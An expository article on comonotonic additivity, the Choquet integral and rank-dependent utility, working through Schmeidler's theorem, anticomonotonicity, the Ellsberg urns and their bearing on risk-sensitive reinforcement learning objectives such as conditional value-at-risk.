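# Comonotonic additivity, rank-dependent utility and risk-sensitive objectives for AI agents

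## Expected utility and the assumption that value adds up over events

A rule that assigns a single value to an uncertain prospect is comonotonically additive if the value of the sum of two prospects equals the sum of their separate values whenever both prospects rank the possible states of the world in the same way. Expected value, the ordinary average, is additive for every pair of prospects. Rank-dependent utility, a family of models that the economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler initiated in the 1980s, is additive only for pairs that rank the states in the same way, once payoffs are measured in utility. The same restriction applies to conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst share of outcomes, which researchers in finance and machine learning use to make decisions more cautious. Under these rules, an event can weigh more when its outcome is bad relative to the others.

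Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, has no room for such shifting weights.

### Acts, lotteries and utility

Decision theorists describe an uncertain choice with a set of *states*, exactly one of which is true, but the agent does not know which. An *event* is a set of states. An *act*, or gamble, assigns an outcome to every state. For example, a race between three horses has three states, one for each possible winner. A bet that pays $3 if the first horse wins, nothing if the second wins and $7 if the third wins is the act (3, 0, 7). A *lottery* lists the outcomes and their probabilities, but not which state produces each one. If each horse has a one-in-three chance of winning, (3, 0, 7) and (7, 3, 0) are different acts that yield the same lottery.

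An outcome's *utility* is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how to measure it. Someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but once they are chosen, every other utility is fixed.

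Suppose now that the events E₁, …, Eₙ cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and that the act f yields the outcome f₁ on E₁, f₂ on E₂ and so on. With P for probability and u for utility, the expected utility of f is

EU(f) = P(E₁)·u(f₁) + P(E₂)·u(f₂) + … + P(Eₙ)·u(fₙ).

Each event contributes one term to expected utility, and the term for E₁ depends only on the probability of E₁ and the outcome if E₁ occurs. However much the payoff on E₂ rises, the contribution of E₁ stays the same. Value adds up over events in this sense, and that is a substantive assumption about how an agent should choose.

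### Independence and the sure-thing principle

For lotteries, the assumption takes the form of the *independence axiom*. If an agent finds lottery P at least as good as lottery Q, then for any lottery R and any probability λ, she must find "P with probability λ, otherwise R" at least as good as "Q with probability λ, otherwise R". The part that the two mixtures share must not affect the comparison.

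John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent who satisfies independence and three other axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. The other three are completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (its ranking has no cycles) and continuity (for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good). The core of the proof is a series of substitutions. By continuity, each prize is exactly as good as some lottery over the best and worst prizes, as in the Bangkok example. By independence, the agent can replace each prize in a lottery with its equivalent without making the whole better or worse. After the last replacement, only the best and worst prizes remain, and the total chance of the best one is the sum of each original prize's probability times its utility. The agent prefers a higher chance of the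 best prize, so it ranks lotteries by that sum. Without independence, the replacements could change the lottery's value, and the proof would fail.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain that the two applied probability mixing to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is. Jacob Marschak and John Nash stated the condition explicitly in work published in 1950.

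The usual argument for the independence axiom is that the prizes of a lottery exclude one another, so one prize cannot make another more or less valuable. A left shoe is worth more to someone who owns the right one, so the values of shoes do not simply add up, but nobody receives two prizes from one lottery. The economist Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated over the axiom, first accepted it when the statistician Leonard Savage showed him an argument from betting losses, and later found mutual exclusion the more convincing reason. Mutual exclusion does rule out the complementarity found between shoes. It is less clear whether it also rules out caring about a lottery's spread or worst case, since these are features of the whole lottery that no single prize has.

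Savage's *sure-thing principle* is the counterpart of independence when probabilities are not given. It requires that a preference between two acts not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. The following bets on the three horses adapt an example from Fishburn and Wakker.

| Act | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $3 | $0 | $7 |
| g | $3 | $2 | $4 |
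| f′ | $9 | $0 | $7 |
| g′ | $9 | $2 | $4 |

If the first horse wins, the choice between f and g makes no difference, and the same holds for f′ and g′. The two pairs are identical in the remaining columns. Anyone who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′.

Savage used the name more loosely. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage drew two postulates from this reasoning. The first, P2, is the condition on the horse bets, and most current writers mean P2 alone when they speak of the sure-thing principle. The second, P3, requires that putting a better outcome on an event improves an act, as long as the agent does not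 treat the event as impossible. Neither postulate implies the other, so an agent can violate P2 and still satisfy P3. Such an agent never prefers an act whose outcome is worse in every state. Most rivals of expected utility weaken P2 and keep P3.

The link between the sure-thing principle and additivity is exact. Take three or more events, each of which can influence the agent's preferences, and assume the standard ordering and continuity conditions. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that the agent then satisfies the sure-thing principle if and only if some functions V₁, …, Vₙ represent her preferences by the sum

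V(f) = V₁(f₁) + V₂(f₂) + … + Vₙ(fₙ).

The principle is easy to derive from the sum. If two acts agree on an event, that event adds the same number to both sums, and the number cancels. Deriving the sum from the principle is much harder.

This sum is more general than expected utility, because the functions may differ from event to event by more than a probability, as they would for someone who values money more in a war than in peace. Savage needed further postulates to exclude such cases. When probabilities are known and the agent cares only about the lottery that an act produces, however, Fishburn and Wakker derive expected utility from the sum with a short argument. If the states are divided into n equally likely events, shuffling the payoffs among them leaves the lottery unchanged, and so must leave the value unchanged. The functions Vⱼ must then be the same up to an additive constant.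 Multiplying that common function by n gives a utility function u, and each event contributes u(fⱼ)/n, its probability times the utility of its outcome. Continuity extends the result to events of unequal probability. For such an agent, the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent.

### Two ways to dislike a coin toss

A gamble pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its mean payoff is $50, but Anna and Ben would each trade it for as little as $25 for certain, though for different reasons.

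Anna's utility for money is the square root of the amount. The gamble gives her ½·√100 + ½·√0 = 5, which is the utility of $25. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before (*diminishing marginal utility*). Ben values every dollar equally, but he squares the probability of the good result. The $100 gets a weight of (½)² = ¼ and the zero gets the remaining ¾, so the gamble is worth $25 to him. When there are more than two outcomes, Ben ranks them from best to worst and weights each by the squared probability of doing at least that well, minus the squared probability of doing better.

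Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, calls attitudes like Ben's "probabilistic risk aversion". Expected utility theory can describe only Anna, because it models every attitude to risk through the utility function. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, developed a theory for agents like Ben by replacing independence over mixtures of probabilities with independence over mixtures of payments.

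One coin toss is not enough to distinguish the two, but adding a second is. If the second coin lands heads, the agent receives the same payoff c whichever act she chose. If it lands tails, the safe act pays $25 and the risky act pays an amount determined by the first coin. The sure-thing principle requires that her choice between the safe and risky acts not depend on c.

| Common payoff c | Anna: safe, risky (utility) | Ben: safe, risky (dollars) | Ben's choice |
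|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 6.25, 6.25 | indifferent |
| $25 | 5, 5 | 25, 18.75 | safe |
| $100 | 7.5, 7.5 | 43.75, 56.25 | risky |

Anna is indifferent in every row, because c adds the same amount to both of her sums. Ben's preference changes twice. The second coin has a probability of ½ of landing tails throughout, but in the safe act Ben gives that event a weight of ¼ when c is $0, because the $25 is then the better outcome, and ¾ when c is $100, because it is then the worse one. When c is $25, the safe act pays $25 for certain, while the risky act has a ¼ chance of paying nothing, which Ben gives a weight of 7/16. If the risky prize were one cent larger, the first two rows would show the pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in the 1950s, in which people accept a risk in one setting but refuse it when the alternative is certain.

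People have long disputed whether it means anything to say that Anna enjoys extra dollars less. Wakker describes the view, dominant since the 1950s, that a utility function inferred from risky choices only summarizes those choices and does not apply elsewhere. He argues instead for a single notion of utility that has meaning even without risk. The table does not depend on who is right. Anna and Ben choose differently as c changes, and an observer could find that out without any opinion about what utility is.

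### Policies and returns in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from samples of its interaction with an environment. Researchers usually model the environment as a *Markov decision process*. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor γ. At each step the program observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t so that later rewards count for less.

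A state of a Markov decision process is the situation at one step, such as a robot's position, whereas a state of the world in Savage's sense specifies every chance outcome over the whole run. Given a state of the world, a policy leads to one definite return, so in Savage's terms the policy is an act and its return is the payoff.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest mean return. The mean makes the problem tractable, because the best achievable value V*(s) from a state s obeys the Bellman equation,

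V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ],

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The sum over next states has the same structure as the sum over events in expected utility. Each possible next state contributes a term that does not depend on what would have happened in the others, so an algorithm can work out the best continuation from each one separately and then combine the results.

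The mean also doesn't show how much returns vary from run to run. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A doctor might prefer a milder treatment with a slightly worse result for the majority. *Risk-sensitive* reinforcement learning therefore maximises a different functional of the return distribution, meaning a different rule for turning the whole distribution into one number. Early work used Anna's approach, applying an exponential utility function to the total cost and optimising the mean of the result. Rigter objects that it is hard to shape such a function to produce the desired behaviour. Much recent work uses conditional value-at-risk, which leaves the payoffs unchanged and, like Ben, puts more weight on the bad ones. At a level of one half, it averages the worse half of the outcomes, so it assigns a value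 of $0 to the coin toss that Anna and Ben value at $25.

A program that maximises this criterion gives up the sure-thing principle, so each event is no longer guaranteed to make a fixed contribution. Ben's weights are not arbitrary, however, because they sum to one and change only when the ranking of the states changes. This leaves open how much of additivity survives when ranks matter, and what an agent loses by giving up the rest. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson argues that an otherwise rational agent who violates independence can end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even when she knows in advance every choice she will face.

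## Comonotonic acts, the Choquet integral and Schmeidler's theorem

Suppose from now on that payoffs are in units of utility, so that two acts can be added state by state. Ben's weights depend only on how an act ranks the states, so when two acts rank the states alike, the value his rule gives their sum is the sum of their separate values. In 1986 David Schmeidler showed exactly which rules have this property. They include Ben's rule and also rules for agents who have no probabilities to work with.

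### Acts that rank the states alike

Two acts f and g are *comonotonic* if there are no two states s and t with f(s) > f(t) and g(s) < g(t). Equivalently, the product (f(s) − f(t))·(g(s) − g(t)) is never negative. In the race between three horses, (10, 4, 0) and (6, 2, 1) are comonotonic, because both pay most if horse 1 wins and least if horse 3 wins. The acts (10, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 10) are not comonotonic, even though they yield the same lottery if the horses are equally likely to win. Comonotonicity therefore depends on which state produces which payoff and not on the lottery.

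A constant act has the same payoff in every state, so it is comonotonic with every act. Comonotonicity is therefore not transitive. The constant act (1, 1, 1) is comonotonic with both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but those two rank horses 1 and 2 in opposite ways. The non-constant act (1, 1, 0) is also comonotonic with both, because it is tied on horses 1 and 2, the only pair they rank in opposite ways. If an act has no ties, any two acts comonotonic with it are also comonotonic with each other, because neither can reverse its ranking of the states.

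A hedge is an act whose payoffs are high where another act's are low, so that the sum varies less than its parts. Comonotonic acts cannot hedge each other, because their payoffs never move in opposite directions between two states. The difference between any two states in the sum is therefore as large as the differences in the two acts added together. For example, the comonotonic acts f = (10, 4, 0) and g = (6, 2, 1) have ranges of 10 and 5, and their sum (16, 6, 1) has a range of 15. Adding h = (0, 4, 10) to f instead gives (10, 8, 10), which has a range of 2.

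Two acts f and g are comonotonic if and only if both are non-decreasing functions of some common quantity, such as their sum. If f + g is higher in state s than in state t, neither act can be lower in s, because comonotonicity would then make the other no higher and the sum would be lower. A share and a call option on it, the right to buy the share at a fixed price, are comonotonic because both are non-decreasing functions of the share price. Positive correlation is a much weaker condition. Two shares that nearly always rise and fall together are not comonotonic if they rank even one pair of states in opposite ways.

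### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A *capacity* v assigns a number to every event, with 0 for the impossible event, 1 for the certain event, and v(A) ≤ v(B) whenever A implies B. A probability is a capacity that also satisfies v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) whenever A and B are mutually exclusive. Without this additivity, v(A) need not measure how likely A is, so it is safer to read v(A) as the value of the *unit bet* on A, which pays 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise.

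Ben's capacity is the square of the probability, which gives 1/9 to each of three equally likely horses and 4/9 to each pair. Another capacity, with rounder numbers, gives 0.2 to each horse and 0.5 to each pair. An agent with this second capacity values a unit bet on horse 1 at 0.2 and a unit bet on the other two at 0.5, a total of 0.7, although holding both bets guarantees a payoff of 1.

Gustave Choquet introduced capacities in the 1950s, along with a way to average with respect to them. The method cuts an act into horizontal layers, each a bet on one event, and values each layer using the capacity of its event. The act f = (10, 4, 0) has two layers.

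| Layer | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 | Capacity of the event that pays | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| From 4 to 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Whole act | 10 | 4 | 0 | | 3.2 |

In general, list the payoffs from best to worst as x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, and let Sⱼ be the event that contains the j best-ranked states. The *Choquet integral* of f is

C(f) = (x₁ − x₂)·v(S₁) + (x₂ − x₃)·v(S₂) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ)·v(Sₙ₋₁) + xₙ.

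The last term is the part of the payoff that the agent gets in every state, so it counts in full, even when it is negative. Collecting the terms by payoff gives the same number in another form,

C(f) = π₁·x₁ + π₂·x₂ + … + πₙ·xₙ, where πⱼ = v(Sⱼ) − v(Sⱼ₋₁) and v(S₀) = 0.

Each πⱼ is a *decision weight*, the increase in capacity when a state is added to the set of states ranked above it. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. For f they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, from the best payoff to the worst. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, writes the integral in this second form and uses it to combine an option's scores on several criteria when some criteria reinforce or duplicate one another.

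With infinitely many states the layers become infinitely thin, and the sum turns into an area. The general formula is

C(f) = ∫ v(f > x) dx over positive x, minus ∫ (1 − v(f > x)) dx over negative x,

where v(f > x) is the capacity of the event that f pays more than x.

The integral is additive for f and g but not for f and h.

| Act | Payoffs | Weights times payoffs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | (10, 4, 0) | 0.2·10 + 0.3·4 + 0.5·0 | 3.2 |
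| g | (6, 2, 1) | 0.2·6 + 0.3·2 + 0.5·1 | 2.3 |
| f + g | (16, 6, 1) | 0.2·16 + 0.3·6 + 0.5·1 | 5.5 |
| h | (0, 4, 10) | 0.5·0 + 0.3·4 + 0.2·10 | 3.2 |
| f + h | (10, 8, 10) | 0.5·10 + 0.5·8 | 9.0 |

The values of f and g sum to 5.5, which is also the value of f + g. The values of f and h sum to 6.4, but f + h is worth 9. The worst result has a weight of 0.5 in both f and h, but it is a win by horse 3 in f and a win by horse 1 in h. Adding f and h offsets both of these bad results, so the worst result of f + h is a win by horse 2, which still pays 8.

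Reversing an act's sign also reverses its ranking of the states. The act −f pays (−10, −4, 0), and its value is 0.2·0 − 0.3·4 − 0.5·10 = −6.2. The agent would therefore pay at most 3.2 to receive f, but would ask for at least 6.2 to agree to pay f to someone else. For an agent who maximises expected value, the two prices are equal.

### Schmeidler's theorem

Let I be a rule that gives a number to every bounded act. Schmeidler proved that I is the Choquet integral for some capacity if and only if it meets three conditions, which *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) states in current notation:

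- I is monotone: if f pays at least as much as g in every state, then I(f) ≥ I(g).
- I is comonotonically additive: I(f + g) = I(f) + I(g) whenever f and g are comonotonic.
- I is normalised: the sure payoff of 1 has the value 1.

None of the conditions mentions a capacity or a decision weight.

A Choquet integral meets these conditions. If f and g are comonotonic and there are finitely many states, ranking the states by f + g also ranks them by f and by g, apart from ties, which do not affect the integral. Decision weights depend only on the ranking, so the integrals of f, g and f + g all use the same weights, and the integral of f + g is the sum of the other two. Monotonicity holds because raising payoffs never shrinks the event that the payoff exceeds x. Normalisation is immediate.

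For the converse, suppose that I meets the three conditions, and define v(A) as the value of I at the unit bet on A. The zero act is comonotonic with itself, so I(0) = I(0) + I(0), and hence I(0) = 0. The impossible event therefore has v = 0. The certain event has v = 1 by normalisation, and v never falls as an event grows by monotonicity, so v is a capacity.

A unit bet on A is comonotonic with itself, so n copies of it are worth n·v(A). A bet of 1/n is therefore worth v(A)/n, and a bet of m/n is worth (m/n)·v(A). If the stake is irrational, then by monotonicity the value lies between those of nearby fractions. So a bet that pays any positive amount c on A is worth c·v(A). By the same reasoning, a constant c is worth c. This also holds for negative constants, because c and −c are comonotonic and sum to zero.

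The rest is an induction on the number of different payoffs. An act with only one payoff is a constant, and I already agrees with the Choquet integral there. Suppose that the two agree for all acts with k different payoffs, and let f have k + 1. Call its best payoff x₁, its second-best x₂, and the event on which it pays the best one A. Now lower the payoff on A from x₁ to x₂, and call the result f*. Then

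f = f* + (a bet that pays x₁ − x₂ on A).

For f = (10, 4, 0), f* is (4, 4, 0) and the bet is (6, 0, 0). The two are comonotonic because both are highest on A. Comonotonic additivity therefore gives I(f) = I(f*) + (x₁ − x₂)·v(A). The act f* has only k payoffs, so I(f*) = C(f*) by assumption, and the other term is the top layer of the Choquet integral of f. Hence I(f) = C(f).

This proves the theorem for step functions, the acts with finitely many payoffs. Any other bounded act lies between two step functions that differ by an arbitrarily small constant. By monotonicity, its value lies between theirs, and because the gap between those values can be made arbitrarily small, only one value is possible.

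The induction needs less than full comonotonic additivity, because it only adds a bet to the top of an act, combines bets on the same event, or adds constants. Couceiro and Marichal (2010), in *Axiomatizations of Lovász extensions of pseudo-Boolean functions*, show that for finitely many states, comonotonic additivity is equivalent to requiring additivity only when an act is split at some level c into the part below c and the part above it. Their work also shows why the theorem needs monotonicity or some other regularity condition. The equation φ(x + y) = φ(x) + φ(y) has solutions other than straight lines, with graphs that come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane, and a rule built from such a solution could be comonotonically additive without being any kind of average.

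Principi, Wakker and Wang (2025), in *Anticomonotonicity for preference axioms*, point out that Bernd Anger published a more general theorem in 1977. Anger required additivity only for pairs of acts f and g where, in every state, f is at its best or g is at its worst. All such pairs are comonotonic, and they include every pair used in the induction above. Principi and colleagues suspect that Schmeidler's condition became popular because it is more intuitive.

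Marichal reports that a monotone rule for two states is a Choquet integral if it respects changes of unit and zero, meaning that doubling all payoffs doubles the value and adding 5 to all payoffs adds 5 to the value. Any act on two states is a constant plus a bet on the better state, so these requirements already determine its value. Comonotonic additivity adds a further requirement only when there are at least three states, because an act can then have a payoff between its best and its worst.

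### Rank cones

The theorem also has a geometric form. A set of n states has n! possible rankings, and each ranking defines a region of acts whose payoffs follow it. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, calls such a region a *rank cone*. Two acts are comonotonic if and only if they share at least one cone. With two states, each act is a point in the plane, and the cones are the two halves on either side of the diagonal of constant acts. With three states, the cones are six wedges that meet along the line of constant acts.

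Within a cone the decision weights do not change, so the Choquet integral is an ordinary expectation there. In the cone that ranks horse 1 above horse 2 and horse 2 above horse 3, the agent with capacities 0.2 and 0.5 behaves as if it maximises expected value with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). This cone contains f, g and f + g. The act h is in the opposite cone, where the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The act f + h has equal payoffs for horses 1 and 3, so it lies on the border between two further cones, with probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Both give f + h a value of 9. An observer who offered the agent only choices from one cone would see behaviour consistent with maximising expected value.

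*Axiomatizations of signed discrete Choquet integrals* (2010) states the same linearity in terms of mixtures. On finitely many states, a rule is linear on each cone, up to a constant, exactly when the value of any mixture of two comonotonic acts equals the same mixture of their values. This connects Schmeidler's theorem with the independence axiom, which is about mixtures rather than sums.

The probabilities for different cones are linked. An act that pays one amount on A and a smaller amount elsewhere belongs to every cone that ranks the states in A above all the others, and its value must be the same in each of those cones. The total probability of A must therefore also be the same in each, and this common value is v(A). Ozbek uses this argument to build a single capacity from the separate cones. With four states, the 24 cones would have 72 free probabilities if they were unrelated, whereas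 a capacity has only 14 free values.

If the same probabilities apply in every cone, the rule is ordinary expected value. Marichal states that a Choquet integral is additive for all pairs of acts if and only if it is a weighted average with fixed weights.

Comonotonic additivity also prevents the weights from depending on how well off the agent is. A constant is comonotonic with every act, so adding 5 to every payoff must add exactly 5 to the value. Ozbek drops this requirement by giving each level of value its own capacity. He proves that the capacity is the same at all levels if and only if adding a constant to an act always adds that constant to its value. He cites experiments by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido (2019), who found that aversion to unknown probabilities tends to decrease as people become better off. If that is right, comonotonic additivity is only an approximation for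 people, although a designer can still impose it on a machine.

### When every combination is worth at least its parts

In the example, combining f with h added value. Some capacities have the opposite effect on certain pairs. Schmeidler's Proposition 3 identifies those for which a combination is never worth less than its parts. Define the *core* of a capacity v as the set of all probabilities p with p(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. The following conditions are equivalent:

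- v is *convex*: v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(A or B) + v(A and B) for all events A and B.
- The integral is *superadditive*: C(f + g) ≥ C(f) + C(g) for all acts f and g.
- C(f) is the lowest expected value of f under any probability in the core.

The proof is a cycle of implications. If C(f) is the minimum expectation of f over the core, then C is superadditive, because the probability that minimises the expectation of f + g gives f and g each an expectation at least as large as its own minimum.

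If C is superadditive, then v is convex. The unit bets on A and on B together pay 2 if both events occur and 1 if only one does. The unit bets on "A or B" and on "A and B" have the same total payoff. These two bets are comonotonic because "A and B" lies inside "A or B", so the value of their sum under C is v(A or B) + v(A and B). By superadditivity, this is at least v(A) + v(B), as convexity requires.

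The remaining step is from convexity to the minimum. Suppose there are finitely many states, ranked by f as s₁, s₂, …, sₙ from best to worst, and treat the decision weights π₁, …, πₙ as a probability p. Then C(f) is the expected value of f under p. To see that p is in the core, take any event A and add its states one at a time in ranked order. Each state sⱼ is added to the states of A ranked above it, whereas πⱼ is the increase in capacity when sⱼ is added to all the states ranked above it. Convexity means that a state adds at least as much capacity to a larger event as to a smaller one it contains, so the increase for A is at most πⱼ. Summing over the states in A gives v(A) ≤ p(A).

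No other probability q in the core can give f a lower expected value than p does. We can again cut f into layers, each a bet on some Sⱼ. Because q(Sⱼ) ≥ v(Sⱼ), each layer is worth at least as much under q as in the Choquet integral, so p attains the minimum.

The capacity with 0.2 for each horse and 0.5 for each pair is convex. A probability in its core must give every horse at least 0.2 and every pair at least 0.5, so no horse has more than 0.5. The core is a hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same probabilities that belong to the six cones. For f, the worst corner puts 0.5 on horse 3. For f + h, the worst case in the core puts 0.5 on horse 2, and the value is still 9.

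The core can include probabilities that the agent does not consider possible. Ben knows that a coin is fair, but his capacity gives 1/4 to heads and 1/4 to tails, so its core contains every probability of heads from 1/4 to 3/4. He bets as if the coin might always be biased against him.

For infinitely many states, the equivalence between convexity and superadditivity is harder to prove. Alfonsi (2015), in *A simple proof for the convexity of the Choquet integral*, notes that proofs go back to Choquet and that most are quite involved. He proves the version with the inequalities for the capacity and the integral both reversed, without using the core. He first reduces the problem to acts with whole-number payoffs. He then applies the inequality for the capacity to pairs of successive payoff levels, which replaces the acts with others about half as large, and repeats this until only payoffs of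 0 and 1 remain.

Without convexity, the other two conditions both fail. Suppose each horse has capacity 0 and each pair has capacity 0.6. This is not convex, because the capacities of two overlapping pairs sum to 1.2, while those of their union and their common horse sum to 1. The acts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are worth 0.6 each, but their sum (1, 2, 1) is worth only 1. The core still exists and consists of the probabilities that give no horse more than 0.4. For (10, 5, 0), each of these probabilities gives an expected value of at least 4, but the Choquet integral is 3.

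Not every cautious rule is a Choquet integral. Suppose an agent considers two probability distributions possible, (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and values each act at the lower of its two expected values. This rule is monotone, normalised and superadditive. It gives 0.3 to (1, 0, 0) and 0.6 to (1, 1, 0), but it gives their sum, (2, 1, 0), 1.2 rather than 0.9. The two acts are comonotonic, so by Schmeidler's theorem the rule is not a Choquet integral. The agent values the sum more than the two acts separately, even though neither hedges the other, because each has its lower expected value under a different distribution.

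### Why the restriction is to comonotonic acts

Comonotonic pairs are exactly the pairs for which every Choquet integral is additive. If f and g are not comonotonic, there are states s and t with f(s) > f(t) and g(s) < g(t). Under the capacity that gives 1 to every event containing both s and t, and 0 to all others, the integral of an act is the lower of its payoffs in s and t, which is f(t) for f and g(s) for g. The sum f + g pays more than f(t) + g(s) in both states, so its integral is greater than the sum of the integrals of f and g.

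The Choquet integral for a particular capacity may be additive for many more pairs of acts than the comonotonic ones. *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) examines this for rules based on known probabilities. Two acts may rank many states differently but agree on which states make up the worst 5% or 10% of outcomes. The paper proves that a quantile, such as the payoff that marks off the worst 10%, is additive for all acts that agree in this way on a series of shares approaching 10% from below, and that no weaker agreement is enough. For conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst 10%, additivity requires only that the two acts have the same states in that 10%, however differently they rank them.

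Two acts f and g are *anticomonotonic* if f and −g are comonotonic, which means that whenever f is strictly better in one state than in another, g is not. For example, f = (10, 4, 0) and h = (0, 4, 10) are anticomonotonic. Unlike comonotonic acts, which offer no opportunity to hedge, anticomonotonic acts offer the most. Principi and colleagues show that additivity for anticomonotonic pairs alone implies full additivity, so this restriction does not produce another family of rules as Schmeidler's does.

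Their proof for finitely many states is short. Suppose that I is additive for anticomonotonic pairs. An act f and its negative −f are anticomonotonic and sum to zero, so I(−f) = −I(f). Next, let f and g be comonotonic. Then f + g and −g are anticomonotonic, and their sum is f, so

I(f) = I(f + g) + I(−g) = I(f + g) − I(g).

This is comonotonic additivity. To show that I is additive for any two acts f and g, we number the states and write each act as the sum of a rising part, which never falls as the state number increases, and a falling part, which never rises. For example, (0, 5, 3) is (0, 5, 5) plus (0, 0, −2). The two rising parts are comonotonic with each other, as are the two falling parts, and any rising part is anticomonotonic with any falling part. I(f + g) is therefore the sum of the values of the four parts, which equals I(f) + I(g). With infinitely many states, monotonicity or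 continuity is enough to extend the result. Principi and colleagues leave open whether it holds without either.

The capacity with 0.2 and 0.5 fails at the first step, since f is worth 3.2 and −f is worth −6.2. The rank cones explain why the two restrictions differ so much. If f and g are comonotonic, then f, g and f + g all lie in one cone, so comonotonic additivity relates the weights of two cones only where their borders meet. Anticomonotonic acts generally lie in opposite cones, and every act is the sum of a rising part and a falling part. Additivity for anticomonotonic pairs therefore forces all the cones to use the same probabilities.

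Principi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for preferences. For acts, independence means that if an act and a sure payoff are equally good, they stay equally good when each is mixed in the same way with a third act. In 1989 Schmeidler required this only for comonotonic mixtures and obtained Choquet expected utility, a model of preference built on the Choquet integral. Principi and colleagues require it only for anticomonotonic mixtures, keep the usual ordering, monotonicity and continuity conditions, and obtain full expected utility.

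The running example shows how the two requirements differ. The agent is indifferent between f and a sure 3.2. If she mixes each of them half and half with g, both mixtures are worth 2.75. If she mixes them with h instead, the mixture with f is (5, 4, 5), worth 4.5, while the mixture with the sure payoff is worth only 3.2. A test of whether an agent maximises expected utility should therefore include hedges.

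The restriction to anticomonotonic acts does weaken a preference for diversification, which requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either. An agent who evaluates acts with a Choquet integral meets this requirement exactly when her capacity is convex. Zaier Aouani, Alain Chateauneuf and Carolina Ventura showed in 2021 that some non-convex capacities also meet it when it is limited to anticomonotonic pairs. Principi and colleagues give an example of an agent who never objects to averaging two equally good acts that move in opposite directions, but who dislikes a partial hedge. Two of the acts in the example can be written on four states as (2, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0). Each is worth 0.2 to her, but their average, (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0), is worth about 0.14.

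The case for expected utility over its rank-dependent rivals thus depends on whether additivity should hold for hedges. A defender of expected utility can again appeal to mutual exclusion, since only one horse will win and f + h then pays just what f and h pay between them. The rank-dependent agent can reply that f + h guarantees at least 8, while f and h each guarantee nothing. Principi and colleagues narrow the dispute without settling it. An agent who accepts additivity for perfect hedges has to accept it for all acts, but one who rejects it for perfect hedges can still accept it for all comonotonic acts.

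## Choquet expected utility and rank-dependent utility as models of preference

Economists took up capacities largely because of a choice problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the agent has no information about how many are red. She names an urn and a colour, draws a ball from that urn, and wins $10 if its colour matches. *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities* (Gilboa, 1987) sets out the four possible bets over four states, where each state gives the colour of a ball drawn from each urn.

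| Bet | A red, B red | A red, B black | A black, B red | A black, B black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red from A | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Black from A | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Red from B | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Black from B | $0 | $10 | $0 | $10 |

People usually do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No assignment of probabilities fits these choices. All four bets have the same two prizes, so the shape of the utility function makes no difference, and an agent who maximises expected utility takes the bet she thinks more likely to win. To prefer both bets on A, she would have to consider red from A more likely than red from B, and black from A more likely than black from B. The two colours from A would then have a higher total probability than the two from B, but both totals must be 1.

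The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. "Red from A" and "red from B" both pay $10 in the first column and $0 in the last. Swapping these two payoffs in both bets turns "red from A" into "black from B" and "red from B" into "black from A". Under the principle, anyone who prefers red from A to red from B should therefore prefer black from B to black from A, but people prefer black from A.

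A capacity can fit the pattern, because the values it gives two complementary events need not sum to 1. Suppose it gives 0.5 to each colour from A and 0.4 to each colour from B. With linear utility, a bet that pays $10 is worth $5 on a colour from A and $4 on a colour from B. The two bets on B hedge each other perfectly, since holding both guarantees $10, so the agent values the pair at $10, which is $2 more than the two bets separately.

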